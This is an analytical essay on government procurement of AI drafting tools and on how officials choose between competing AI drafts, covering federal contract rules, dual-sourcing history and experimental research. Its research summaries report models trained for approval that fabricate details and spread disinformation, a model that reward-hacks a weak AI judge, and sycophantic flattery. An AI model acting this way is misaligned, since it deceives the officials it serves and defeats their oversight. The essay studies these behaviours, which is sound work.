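
### The White House memo on buying AI

The main federal policy on buying AI is *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), memo M-25-22 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. It applies to contracts solicited or renewed since the end of September 2025, and it warns agencies against "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor".

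The memo mainly tries to preserve agencies' ability to switch vendors. Contracts must include terms that keep switching from becoming too expensive, such as requirements for the old vendor to pass on its knowledge, or rights to code and models produced under the contract. Agencies can also favour bidders that avoid minimum spending requirements and exclusive discounts. The memo does not require agencies to use more than one vendor or model, or to obtain more than one draft.

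Two of OMB's provisions could help an agency that wanted competitive drafting anyway. Agencies must use their own data for independent evaluations, and the vendor shouldn't have access to it. An agency could therefore test models on past rules without giving vendors a chance to prepare. It could also give bidders credit for good documentation of how a developer built its foundation model, and for information about subcontractors. These disclosures could reveal some of a model's lineage, but they are optional, and OMB doesn't mention graders or distillation.

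Under another provision, agencies should periodically assess whether an AI system is worth its cost, partly by comparing its effectiveness with that of other systems. This review could lead an agency to drop a second drafter, because a system whose drafts are never chosen will probably look like a waste of money unless the agency also measures how the winning system's drafts change when its rival is absent.

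The memo also has large exceptions. It doesn't cover national security systems or the intelligence agencies. It covers common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text, only if people use them mainly for their AI. An official could therefore get considerable drafting help from software the memo doesn't cover.

Federal procurement law allows agencies to exclude a particular supplier from a competition to establish or maintain an alternative source. The permitted reasons include increasing competition in a way that would probably reduce overall costs, and ensuring a reliable supply. An agency may be able to use this power to keep a second AI vendor, but it would have to justify the decision on one of the permitted grounds, which don't include wanting a draft with a different leaning.

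### The General Services Administration's clause

In autumn 2026, GSA issued a standard contract clause for large language models, GSAR 552.239-7001. The clause took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, a change to GSA's acquisition regulation that comes before formal rulemaking. The deviation remains in force until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulation (GSA, 2026). Contracting officers can also add the clause to existing contracts.

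The clause mainly protects government data. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it applies when the government buys a chatbot, AI agent, AI document tool or similar product that handles government data. It does not cover a contractor's internal use of AI. The duties that Wiley, the trade press and commentators describe all apply to one contractor's system at a time, and none requires more than one model.

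Some of those duties would still be useful to an agency with two drafters. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that a contractor has seven days to tell the government about a change that makes the model's outputs materially more biased or less truthful. The government can also run its own automated tests for bias, which an agency could use to check whether two products still lean in different directions after an update.

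*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post for private buyers, highlights the rules on replacing models. Before withdrawing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new versions side by side, with a minimum of 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. That is enough time for both versions to draft a sample of past rules, if the agency has the sample ready.

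The protection is weaker when the contractor doesn't control the model. The contractor then has to pass on the provider's notice within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access to the successor. In a current example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. If two drafting products ran on that version, an agency using them would have had to replace both within the same 61 days.

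### Who built the model?

Earlier drafts of the clause focused more on who made an AI system. The March 2026 draft would have required contractors to identify any AI system they used to perform a contract, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The June draft separately defined a model's developer, service provider, integrator and operator. GSA removed those four definitions from the final version, and the duties now pass to subcontractors that handle government data.

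Nvidia had argued for this approach, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That is sensible for a clause about data, because a leak does the same damage whoever trained the model. But a buyer who wants competing drafts needs to know who trained each vendor's model, because two vendors could both protect the government's data and still deliver drafts from the same model.

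The final clause does include one source of evidence about lineage. Zava notes that a contractor must provide, through a documented interface, a summary of any routing decisions that the system makes and records. An agency could compare the summaries from two products to find out how often the same model wrote both drafts. The summaries wouldn't show how the developers trained those models.

Procurement rules can also reduce the number of drafters that an agency may use. M-25-22 directs agencies to maximise their use of American AI, and the March draft of GSA's clause went further by prohibiting foreign AI components. The final version is more flexible, because contractors don't have to pass its foreign-control requirements down to suppliers of fully open models, whose architecture, weights, code and data are all public. The exception doesn't cover models with only public weights, which include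 many Chinese open models. Apertus seems closer to fully open, since its developers published its data and code. The exception could make it easier for an American vendor to offer a drafter built on a foreign model, although other rules may still prevent it.

A subtler risk is that the government will push all its vendors in the same direction. An executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA removed most of that language from the clause but kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who supports testing for bias but worries that officials could label any content they dislike as ideological. If every vendor trains its model to pass the same test, all the drafts could lean towards the preferences of whoever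 wrote the test.

An agency that used an AI model to score bidders' sample drafts could unintentionally select vendors whose models resemble the judge, since AI judges tend to favour the output of similar models. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reports that no federal acquisition rule governs how agencies use AI to evaluate bids.

### What happened to the Pentagon's four awards

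In June and July 2025, the US Defense Department gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI separate agreements worth up to $200 million each, without guaranteeing that it would spend that much. The companies were to develop military uses of AI rather than write competing drafts of the same documents.

The department had four suppliers on paper, but they did not become interchangeable. When it launched GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff, in December 2025, Google's Gemini was the first model on it. Anthropic's Claude was for some time the only one of the four companies' models in use on classified networks, so the department largely depended on Anthropic for classified work.

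In early 2026, the Defense Department wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out. The department also declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. A judge in California suspended the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation.

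The government turned to the other suppliers. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks on the day of the president's order. GSA removed Anthropic from its purchasing schedule, and the State Department switched its internal chatbot from Claude to an OpenAI model. A few days later, GSA published the first draft of its AI clause. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* presents the draft as following the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic".

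The parallel awards therefore helped with continuity, since the government already had relationships with companies that could take over. But a six-month phase-out suggests that replacing a model in daily use takes much longer than signing a contract for a rival model. An agency that had used both models for drafting all along would have lost one of its two drafts immediately, but its staff would already have known how to work with the other model.

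Having several suppliers also strengthened the buyer's position in the dispute. A government that can replace a vendor within days can press the others to accept its terms. Buyers normally want this from competition, but it is less reassuring if the buyer is a ministry and people in parliament need an independent draft, because the remaining vendors are those willing to accept the ministry's conditions. The final GSA clause makes removal easier still by letting the government suspend its use of a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed a performance problem.

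### European rules on lots and design contests

European Union procurement law encourages buyers to divide large contracts into lots, which different suppliers can win. Under Article 46 of the 2014 procurement directive, a public body that doesn't divide a contract has to explain why, unless national law makes division compulsory. A body that does divide a contract can limit how many lots one bidder may win. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 similarly requires buyers to consider using lots.

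These rules can keep several vendors in business, but they divide the work between them. If a ministry puts pipeline rules in one lot and aviation rules in another, each official still gets only one draft. To get two, the ministry would have to make the first draft and an independent second draft of the same rules separate lots, and limit each bidder to one lot. It would also have to require models of different lineage, since two bidders could offer the same model.

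The design contest, a procedure in the same directive, is much closer to competitive drafting. Several participants submit plans and a jury chooses between them. Public bodies use it mainly for architecture, planning and engineering, but the definition also covers data processing. The jurors must be independent of the participants and must not know who submitted each entry until they have decided. If participants need a professional qualification, at least a third of the jurors must have it or an equivalent.

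Holding a contest for every regulation would be far too slow, but an agency could easily borrow some features of contests. It could remove the vendors' names from the drafts and require that someone who knows pipelines help choose. It could also pay the losers, as organisers of design contests often do, so that vendors that seldom win still have a reason to take part.

### Paying for a second source

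A buyer who wants a second supplier usually has to give it some of the work. One way is a split award, where suppliers bid for both the whole order and part of it, and the buyer chooses the cheapest combination. The economists James Anton and Dennis Yao showed in papers from 1989 and 1992 that split awards can weaken price competition, because either supplier can prevent a split by asking a very high price for its part.

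Suppose two firms can each make a whole order at a cost of $100 million, or half of it at a cost of $45 million because a smaller order avoids overtime. If the buyer awards everything to the lowest bidder, the firms undercut each other until the price is $100 million. If the buyer allows a split, both firms could bid $110 million for the whole order and $55 million for half. The buyer would then pay $110 million for the two halves, and each firm would make a $10 million profit.

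Neither firm can do better by changing its bids. If one bids $109 million for the whole order, it wins everything but earns only $9 million. If it raises its price for half the order, the split costs more than $110 million, so the buyer gives the whole order to one of the firms, which still earns only $10 million. Splitting the order cuts production costs by $10 million, yet the buyer pays $10 million more. The buyer pays less in other stable outcomes, but never less than $100 million unless a firm bids below its own cost.

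Higher profits for suppliers can still benefit the buyer, because a firm that expects to win part of the order has more reason to invest in a better product beforehand. Anton and Yao (1989) consider innovation as well as price. Whether the buyer gains overall depends on how much that investment improves the product.

### Two fighter engines

The best-known American example is the contest between two fighter engines. In the 1970s, the Air Force depended on Pratt & Whitney's F100 engine, which had problems with stalling and durability, for both the F-15 and the F-16. The Air Force paid General Electric to develop an alternative, which became the F110. In 1984, it awarded General Electric 120 of the next year's 160 engines and Pratt & Whitney the other 40. After that, the companies competed for a share of the order every year.

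The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, reported in 2007 that the Air Force saved about 21% of its expected costs over the first four years of competition. It saved nearly 30% on acquiring the engines and about 16% on operating and supporting them. These figures compare actual costs with earlier forecasts. Competition may not explain the whole difference, because nobody can observe what Pratt & Whitney would have charged without a rival, and engines often become more reliable as their makers correct early faults.

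That uncertainty mattered when the Pentagon had to decide whether the F-35 program should have two competing engines. Pratt & Whitney was making the F135, while General Electric and Rolls-Royce were developing the F136 as an alternative. The GAO estimated in 2007 that competition would cost an extra $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion, and that savings of 10.3% to 12.3% would recover that cost. It thought such savings were reasonable to expect, given the record of the earlier competition.

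Two other studies that Congress had ordered, by the Pentagon's cost analysts and the Institute for Defense Analyses, were less favourable. Much of the disagreement was about maintenance. Maintaining engines over several decades is expensive, so even a small percentage saving would help pay for the second engine, but the institute found no historical data from which to estimate the saving.

The Pentagon first tried to cancel the F136 in 2006, but Congress kept funding it. By 2010, the department put the remaining cost at $2.9 billion and argued that this cost was certain but the savings were not. It ended the contract in April 2011, after the government had spent about $3 billion on development. In July 2014, the Pentagon temporarily grounded the entire F-35 fleet after an engine fire. A second engine might have kept some aircraft flying, but that doesn't show it would have been worth the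 money.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Like an engine maker, an AI vendor with a credible rival has a reason to improve even before the buyer gives that rival any work, just as a strong drafter makes concessions to a weaker one. But the rival must be ready. An agency that cancels its second AI vendor and hopes to bring it back in a crisis will have lost the staff training, security approvals and test results that made that vendor a credible rival.

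But the purpose of a second source is often to get more of the same thing. In the early 1980s, IBM wanted a second supplier for the processors in its personal computers, so Intel licensed its designs to AMD. The arrangement worked because AMD's chips could replace Intel's. The equivalent in AI is a second company that sells access to the same model. That protects an agency if one company's servers fail, but it doesn't provide a competing draft. A rule meant to produce competing drafts has to require different models.

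The costs differ too. When the Air Force bought an engine from General Electric, it needed one fewer from Pratt & Whitney, but an official can have two AI systems each write a complete draft, and the second costs little if the model already exists. Leading developers also sell to millions of other customers, so most would survive without a guaranteed share of an agency's drafting. A guaranteed share makes more sense for a public model or a small specialist company, which may have few other buyers.

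Guaranteed work can also weaken competition. If an agency promises each of two vendors at least 25% of its drafting budget, they compete for only half of it. Under a two-draft rule, the agency could instead pay a modest fee for every usable draft and a larger one for the draft the official adopts. Each vendor would have a reason to keep competing and to make its draft more acceptable than its rival's.

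The veto that Anton and Yao described could still return in another form. If the law requires two independent drafts and only two vendors have separate lineages, the agency needs both of them to issue an important rule, so each can demand a high price. Suppose drafting costs either vendor $1,000 per rule, and a third vendor with a separate lineage could do it for $1,500. Neither of the first two can then charge much more than $1,500, because the agency would replace it with the third. An agency that wants two drafts therefore needs at least three eligible drafters. A public model could be the third, and the agency would have to keep it ready even in years when it buys every draft from the other two.

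## Does the better draft win when people choose?

An agency can pay for three independent drafters and still end up with a poor rule if its officials pick the wrong draft. The theory of competing advisers assumes that the person choosing draws the right conclusions from what they read. But officials may prefer the draft that sounds most confident or is closest to what they already think, and companies that compete for their approval have a reason to supply such drafts.

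Suppose one draft is worth 10 to the official and the other is worth 4. If the official recognises the better one with probability p, the choice is worth on average

10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p.

The chosen draft is worth 9.4 on average if the official picks the better one 90% of the time, 7.6 at 60%, and 7 at 50%, the same as choosing by coin toss. A single draft worth 6 is worse than all of these. It would be better only if the official picked correctly less than a third of the time.

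This depends on the weaker draft being tolerable. If the weaker draft were worth −10 and the fallback 0, an official who picks the better draft 60% of the time would get only 2 on average.

Competition may also make the drafts worse if officials judge badly. Suppose two companies can each submit either a draft worth 10 to the official or a tilted one worth 4. Winning is worth 6 to a company with the better draft and 10 to a company with the tilted one, and losing is worth nothing. If both submit the tilted draft, each wins half the time and makes 5 on average. A company that switches to the better draft wins only when the official recognizes that it is better. If that happens 90% of the time, the company makes 5.4 on average, so it switches, its rival does too, and the official gets 10. If it happens 60% of the time, switching would bring in only 3.6, so both stay with the tilted draft and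 the official gets 4, which is less than the single draft was worth. In this example, competition improves the drafts only if officials recognize the better one more than 83% of the time.

### Competing for approval

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when training rewards a model for winning people over. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. Each model wrote two versions of every message, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, each picked the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained each model on its winning versions. In the variant below, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

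| Model and task | Contests won against the untrained model | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In one case, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, but the trained model wrote that there were 80. In another, it invented a silicone material for a watch case.

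The evidence is much stronger for some tasks than for others. Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. In sales, Llama produced only about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024, and in two of the three runs of the check the rate was 2.54% both before and after training. The abstract reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deception, but these figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3% gain had a 5.7% rise in deception. El and Zou also tried a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar traits. With that audience, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose on average, but disinformation in campaign statements did not.

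Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The simulated audience had seen only the pitches, so it did not penalise the model for inventing details. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrications because they can draw on outside knowledge. An official with time to look up an accident figure could do the same.

The two versions in each training contest came from the same model, so the experiment shows the effect of training for approval, not the effect of having a rival. A company with no competitors could cause the same problem by training its model on which drafts officials sign. A rival might reduce the problem by pointing out the invented details.

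In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems while a weaker AI judge decided whether each solution was right. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its scores kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the same model also played a critic that attacked each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy then stayed near its peak, which was only slightly higher than without the critic (74.7% compared with 72.6%).

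In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer ones. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they also kept the critic from explaining some points properly.

### Flattery and persuasion

A drafter can also win approval by agreeing with the official. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to three unlabelled AI systems, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering one. They were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025)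 found that flattery also increased people's trust in an AI model.

But people may not want unlimited flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money, sometimes after chatting with an AI system. The ordinary system was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported what the person was inclined to do. The gap was 59 points for a more flattering version, which people found slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models and found no significant trend towards more flattery since 2024.

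These results are compatible if people like some flattery and most chatbots already provide about as much as they like. Competition might then keep drafters mildly flattering without making them worse. In the same experiment, the ordinary system also moved people away from their initial leanings on average and made them more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Its advice was apparently useful enough to outweigh the flattery. None of these studies tested officials choosing between legal texts, where feeling understood probably matters less.

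Persuasion may be a bigger problem. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) had people discuss a UK policy position with either an AI system or a human persuader, and found the AI more persuasive than experts. Officials can learn to resist, as *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) found when it had people play the role of a language model in training. This reduced the odds of an AI system persuading them by 42%, so a system that would have persuaded half of them would persuade about 37%. But the training won't help an official choose between drafts if it makes them equally sceptical of every draft.

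### Advice from several AI systems

An official with several drafts also has to decide how much weight to give their agreement. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people one, three or five AI advisers. In the main experiment, 260 people each judged 50 cases of one kind, predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. For each case, they answered, read the advice and answered again. The advisers were simple decision trees, each right in exactly 70% of cases, and GPT-4o wrote explanations of their predictions.

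Before seeing any advice, people were right about 64% of the time. On income, their final answers were right 73.7% of the time with three advisers and 70.6% with one. On dating, median accuracy was 68% with three advisers and 64% with one. The number of advisers made no significant difference on reoffending, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

The split among the advisers had a larger effect. The table shows how often people with five advisers switched from their own answer to the majority's.

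| Split among the advisers | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

A single dissenter made people much more willing to keep their own answer on the reoffending and dating tasks. When the advisers split three to two, their advice didn't significantly improve accuracy on any task. People became more confident after unanimous advice, whether or not it was right. On the income task, people who started with the right answer kept it 21% of the time when all three advisers were wrong, compared with 60% when one of the three agreed with them.

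A unanimous panel is worth following if its members make independent mistakes. Three independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time are right in about 93% of the cases where they agree. Three copies of one adviser always agree and are still right only 70% of the time. Leading AI models probably fall in between, since they share many errors, as Spiro found for forecasts.

An official might receive three drafts that set fixed inspection intervals and one that relies on sensors. The agreement among the three could be evidence that fixed intervals work better, or all three could come from the same model. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that copies of AI systems could create an "artificial majority". Allowing only one draft per model lineage would help prevent this.

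### Judging between arguing AI systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed early results. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer questions about a long text. Debate did better in 2023 and 2024, when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but it often gave judges no advantage when they had the same information as the debaters. An official who could read every source but doesn't have time is probably closer to the judge who couldn't see the text.

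More recent experiments compare debate with a single adviser who argues for one side, which may be the wrong one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, who judged claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. When people started with the right answer and the single adviser argued against it, only 49.3% were still right at the end.

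In the newest experiment, from October 2026, Carro and colleagues asked 507 people about scientific and technological developments that few of them knew well, such as supersonic aircraft. Debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The debate group started below chance because the researchers made sure that about half of the participants held a false belief about the topic. Random answers would have raised the group's accuracy to 50%, so the final 57.6% is less impressive than the 16-point rise.

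Groups did better when their members voted separately after reading the debate. With votes weighted by confidence, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further. An agency could therefore ask several officials to read the drafts and vote before they talk to each other.

If officials recognised the better draft as often as these people recognised the true claim, the choice between drafts worth 10 and 4 would be worth about 7.5 at 57.6% accuracy, 7.9 at 65.3% and 8.2 at 70.1%, all more than the single draft worth 6. But accuracy in every experiment was below the 83% at which, in the earlier example, companies start to submit better drafts. Choosing a rule may also be harder than judging a claim, since each draft can be right about different things.

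In both experiments the same model argued each side, so the benefit came from assigning the two copies opposite positions. An agency could therefore get a useful critique without a second developer's model, but that critique would not fill gaps in the first model's knowledge.

### Ways of presenting the drafts

Critiques by rivals are the most directly tested way to help officials choose. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker AI models judge stronger models' answers to coding and logic problems. A critic helped in three of five pairings, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked the criticism instead of repeating it. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.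 An agency could let each drafter write one short critique of every rival draft, pointing to specific clauses and figures that an official can check.

Showing the drafts side by side can make important differences easier to see. In a 1996 experiment, Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for two music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only the smaller dictionary offered more than people who saw only the larger one. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, because they could tell that 10,000 entries wasn't many. Similarly, an official who reads a draft with a six-month interval may not know whether that is unusual until a rival draft proposes five years. The agency could have every drafter fill in the same table of intervals, penalties, exemptions and costs, since software that marks changes in wording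 is little use for comparing texts written separately.

Hiding who wrote each draft should reduce the advantage of a famous name. In a comparison at a 2017 computer science conference, reviewers who could see authors' names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors than reviewers who couldn't. But officials may still recognise a model's style. Hiding names also doesn't protect against flattery, since the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment didn't know which system was which.

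Setting the criteria beforehand makes it harder to change the standard to suit a favourite. In 2005, the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen found that people choosing a police chief gave more weight to whichever strengths the male candidate had. The bias disappeared when participants committed to criteria before learning the candidates' gender. An official could decide in advance how much weight to give to safety, cost and ease of enforcement. The agency should probably withhold the exact weights until the drafters have submitted, since they may otherwise write to maximise their score. It also needs a way to credit good ideas that the criteria don't cover.

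These older experiments involved dictionaries, papers and job candidates, so the effects on AI drafts may be larger or smaller.

Rejecting every draft also has to be a real option. If one draft is worth −2 and the other −5 compared with keeping the existing rule, an official who picks the better draft is still worse off than if they had rejected both. The experiments by Rahman and Carro and their colleagues made people choose one of two answers, so they can't show how well people use this option. An agency could list the existing rule alongside the drafts in the comparison table, and require as much written justification for accepting a draft as for rejecting them all.

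### Who makes the shortlist?

Reading several drafts, critiques and tables takes time, so officials will be tempted to have an AI system summarise the drafts or pick the best one. That system can then gain the power that competition took away from the drafters.

Suppose again that the official's ideal is 0, the fallback is −10, and two drafters have ideals of 12 and −8. If the official sees both drafts, competition moves them to 0. Now suppose an AI system with an ideal of 12 passes only one draft on to the official. The drafter that shares its ideal can write 10, the most the official will accept, and the system will choose that draft. The other drafter could win only by writing something at least as close to 12, which is far from its own ideal of −8. The official therefore gets 10, the same as with a lone drafter, even though two drafts were written.

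A summary can do similar damage even if it mentions every draft. The official may read that both drafts "set inspection intervals according to risk" and never learn that one of them exempts older pipelines. The summary could also favour the draft the official already prefers. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary AI system gave 63% more arguments for people's initial leanings than against them.

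Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, compared AI systems that sort options with AI systems that choose. In their second study, 348 people picked films, books or podcasts from a list of 150. When ChatGPT sorted the list but left every item visible, people's choices were about as distinctive and varied as with a random order. When an AI agent without personal information chose for them, it picked much more popular titles than they had. The study measured how unusual and varied the choices were, not how good, but it suggests that AI can put drafts in order without much harm if the official looks at all of them, though an official with a deadline may read only the top one.

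Adding more AI judges doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested panels of three small models that judged whether answers were correct. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. Debate doesn't reliably help AI judges either. Carro and colleagues found that, when models had no assigned beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but did not significantly improve most other models' accuracy. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a case, a lone correct copy gave in more often than a lone incorrect one. In panels of different models, a lone incorrect model gave in more often. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues against letting any automated judge make consequential decisions alone, because such judges can be confidently wrong, especially when a bad answer has the better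 style.

The safest arrangement is for the official to see every draft, or at least the table that each drafter fills in. Rivals can check each other's tables for omissions and have a strong reason to do so. If there are too many drafts for this, the agency could let each drafter that misses the shortlist send the official one paragraph on what only its draft offers. Someone other than the vendors would have to make sure that the official reads these paragraphs, much as George wanted someone to manage the debate between a president's advisers.

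## Can the diversity survive cost pressure, and at what price?

Competitive drafting requires several good models and agencies that keep paying for more than one. Cost threatens both, because an agency saves money by using only the best model, and each year fewer developers can afford to keep up with the leaders.

### Why every buyer may pick the same model

Buyers can each make a sensible choice and still end up worse off as a group. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or buy a ranking from an algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. The evaluators make independent mistakes, but if both firms buy the algorithm's ranking, they get the same one. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the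 top remaining candidate in its ranking.

Suppose one candidate is worth 10 to either firm and hundreds of others are worth nothing. An evaluator ranks the valuable candidate first 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. Otherwise, that candidate ends up far down the list. The table shows the average value a firm gets.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses the algorithm | Other firm uses its evaluator |
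|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | 3.50 | 5.25 |
| Its own evaluator | 3.25 | 3.75 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both buy it and each gets 3.5. If both had kept their evaluators, each would have got 3.75, because two independent attempts find the star 75% of the time and one shared attempt finds it only 70% of the time. They would do best together if one used the algorithm and the other used its evaluator, because that combination would find the star 85% of the time. But the firm with the evaluator would then gain by switching to the algorithm.

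Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there is always an algorithm more accurate than the firms' evaluators that both firms will buy and that leaves both worse off. One condition is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The other is that the firm that hires second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

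The losses in their own examples are small. With three candidates and two firms, sharing the algorithm reduces total value by about 4%. With four candidates and three firms, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. The conditions can also fail. In one standard model of ranking, sharing makes no difference, and in a case with 15 candidates, a firm did better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate independent one.

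Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the best possible arrangement is worth at most twice as much as any equilibrium. They consider the people whom firms would hire in the best arrangement. If at least half of their value lies in people whom other firms hire earlier in the equilibrium, the equilibrium includes that half. Otherwise, more than half lies in people who are still available when each firm's turn comes. Each firm could then switch to the ranking it would use in the best arrangement and, on average, hire someone at least as good. Since no firm gains by switching in equilibrium, the firms must already be getting at least half the value of the best arrangement.

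The proof assumes that every ranking is more likely to order two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If there is no limit on how far rankings can violate this assumption, the loss can also be unlimited. The result is therefore less reassuring when AI drafters share a strong bias, because they may consistently rank a worse policy above a better one.

### Does the hiring example apply to drafting?

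Much of the loss in the hiring example arises because two firms can't hire the same person. That loss doesn't occur in drafting, since two agencies can adopt the same good rule.

Azad and Baten model another cost of sameness, which arises when an idea loses value because other people have similar ones. The expected loss to one user of a model is

γ(1 − e^(−XΔ)),

where X is the number of other users, Δ measures how much more alike the model's ideas are than people's, and γ is the value of being distinctive. If Δ is 0.02 and γ is 10, the loss is 1.8 with 10 other users and 8.6 with 100. Each new user adds to everyone else's loss but has no reason to take that into account. This matters for advertising slogans. A pipeline rule loses nothing because a neighbouring country has a similar one, and companies that operate in both countries may prefer it.

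However, agencies that all use one model may learn less about which policies work. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) studies people who repeatedly choose between two options and always pick the one with the better record. If everyone shares one record, a few unlucky early results can make them all abandon the better option for good. The paper proves that, over a long enough period, several groups with separate records identify the better option more often. Suppose sensors are better than fixed pipeline inspections, but there is a 30% chance that early trials go badly enough for a group to give up on them. Everyone sharing one record would then give up on sensors 30% of the time, while three groups with separate records would all give up on them only 2.7% of the time.

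Hedden and Raghavan are nevertheless sceptical of the case against monoculture. A shared system can keep exploring if its users have varied preferences or a few of them like taking risks, and an agency could get some of this benefit by ordering pilot schemes. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025) similarly find in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms can do much better by using a shared ranking strategically than by simply following it.

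Hedden and Raghavan's main reply is that one system can combine many. In their hiring simulations, firms that shared the average of all the separate rankings did best, firms with separate rankings did almost as well, and firms that shared a single ordinary ranking did worst. The equivalent in drafting would be one product that runs several models and merges their ideas. But someone would still have to build those models, and Hedden and Raghavan accept that this may be too expensive. Their simulations also assume that everyone agrees on which candidates are good. When drafters have their own goals, merging their drafts removes the rivalry that makes each concede something to the official.

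The paradox applies most directly to the survival of suppliers. Suppose 100 agencies use the leading model, and a rival needs 20 of them as customers to stay in business. Using the rival as well costs an agency $60,000 a year more than the rival's drafts are worth to it. But the rival's survival is worth $30,000 a year to every agency, because the leading company writes more acceptable drafts when agencies have an alternative. If 20 agencies used the rival, it would cost them a total of $1.2 million a year and bring the 100 agencies $3 million in benefits. None of them will volunteer, because even an agency whose payment decided whether the rival survived would spend $60,000 to gain $30,000.

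### Pressure towards fewer developers

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Trends in AI* that the cost of training leading models grows 3.5-fold a year and the computing power required grows 5-fold. At that rate, a developer that spends $100 million on a training run this year would have to spend about $1.2 billion in two years to keep its place. The estimate is uncertain. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's own database and finds that the cost of the most expensive run has risen only about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars.

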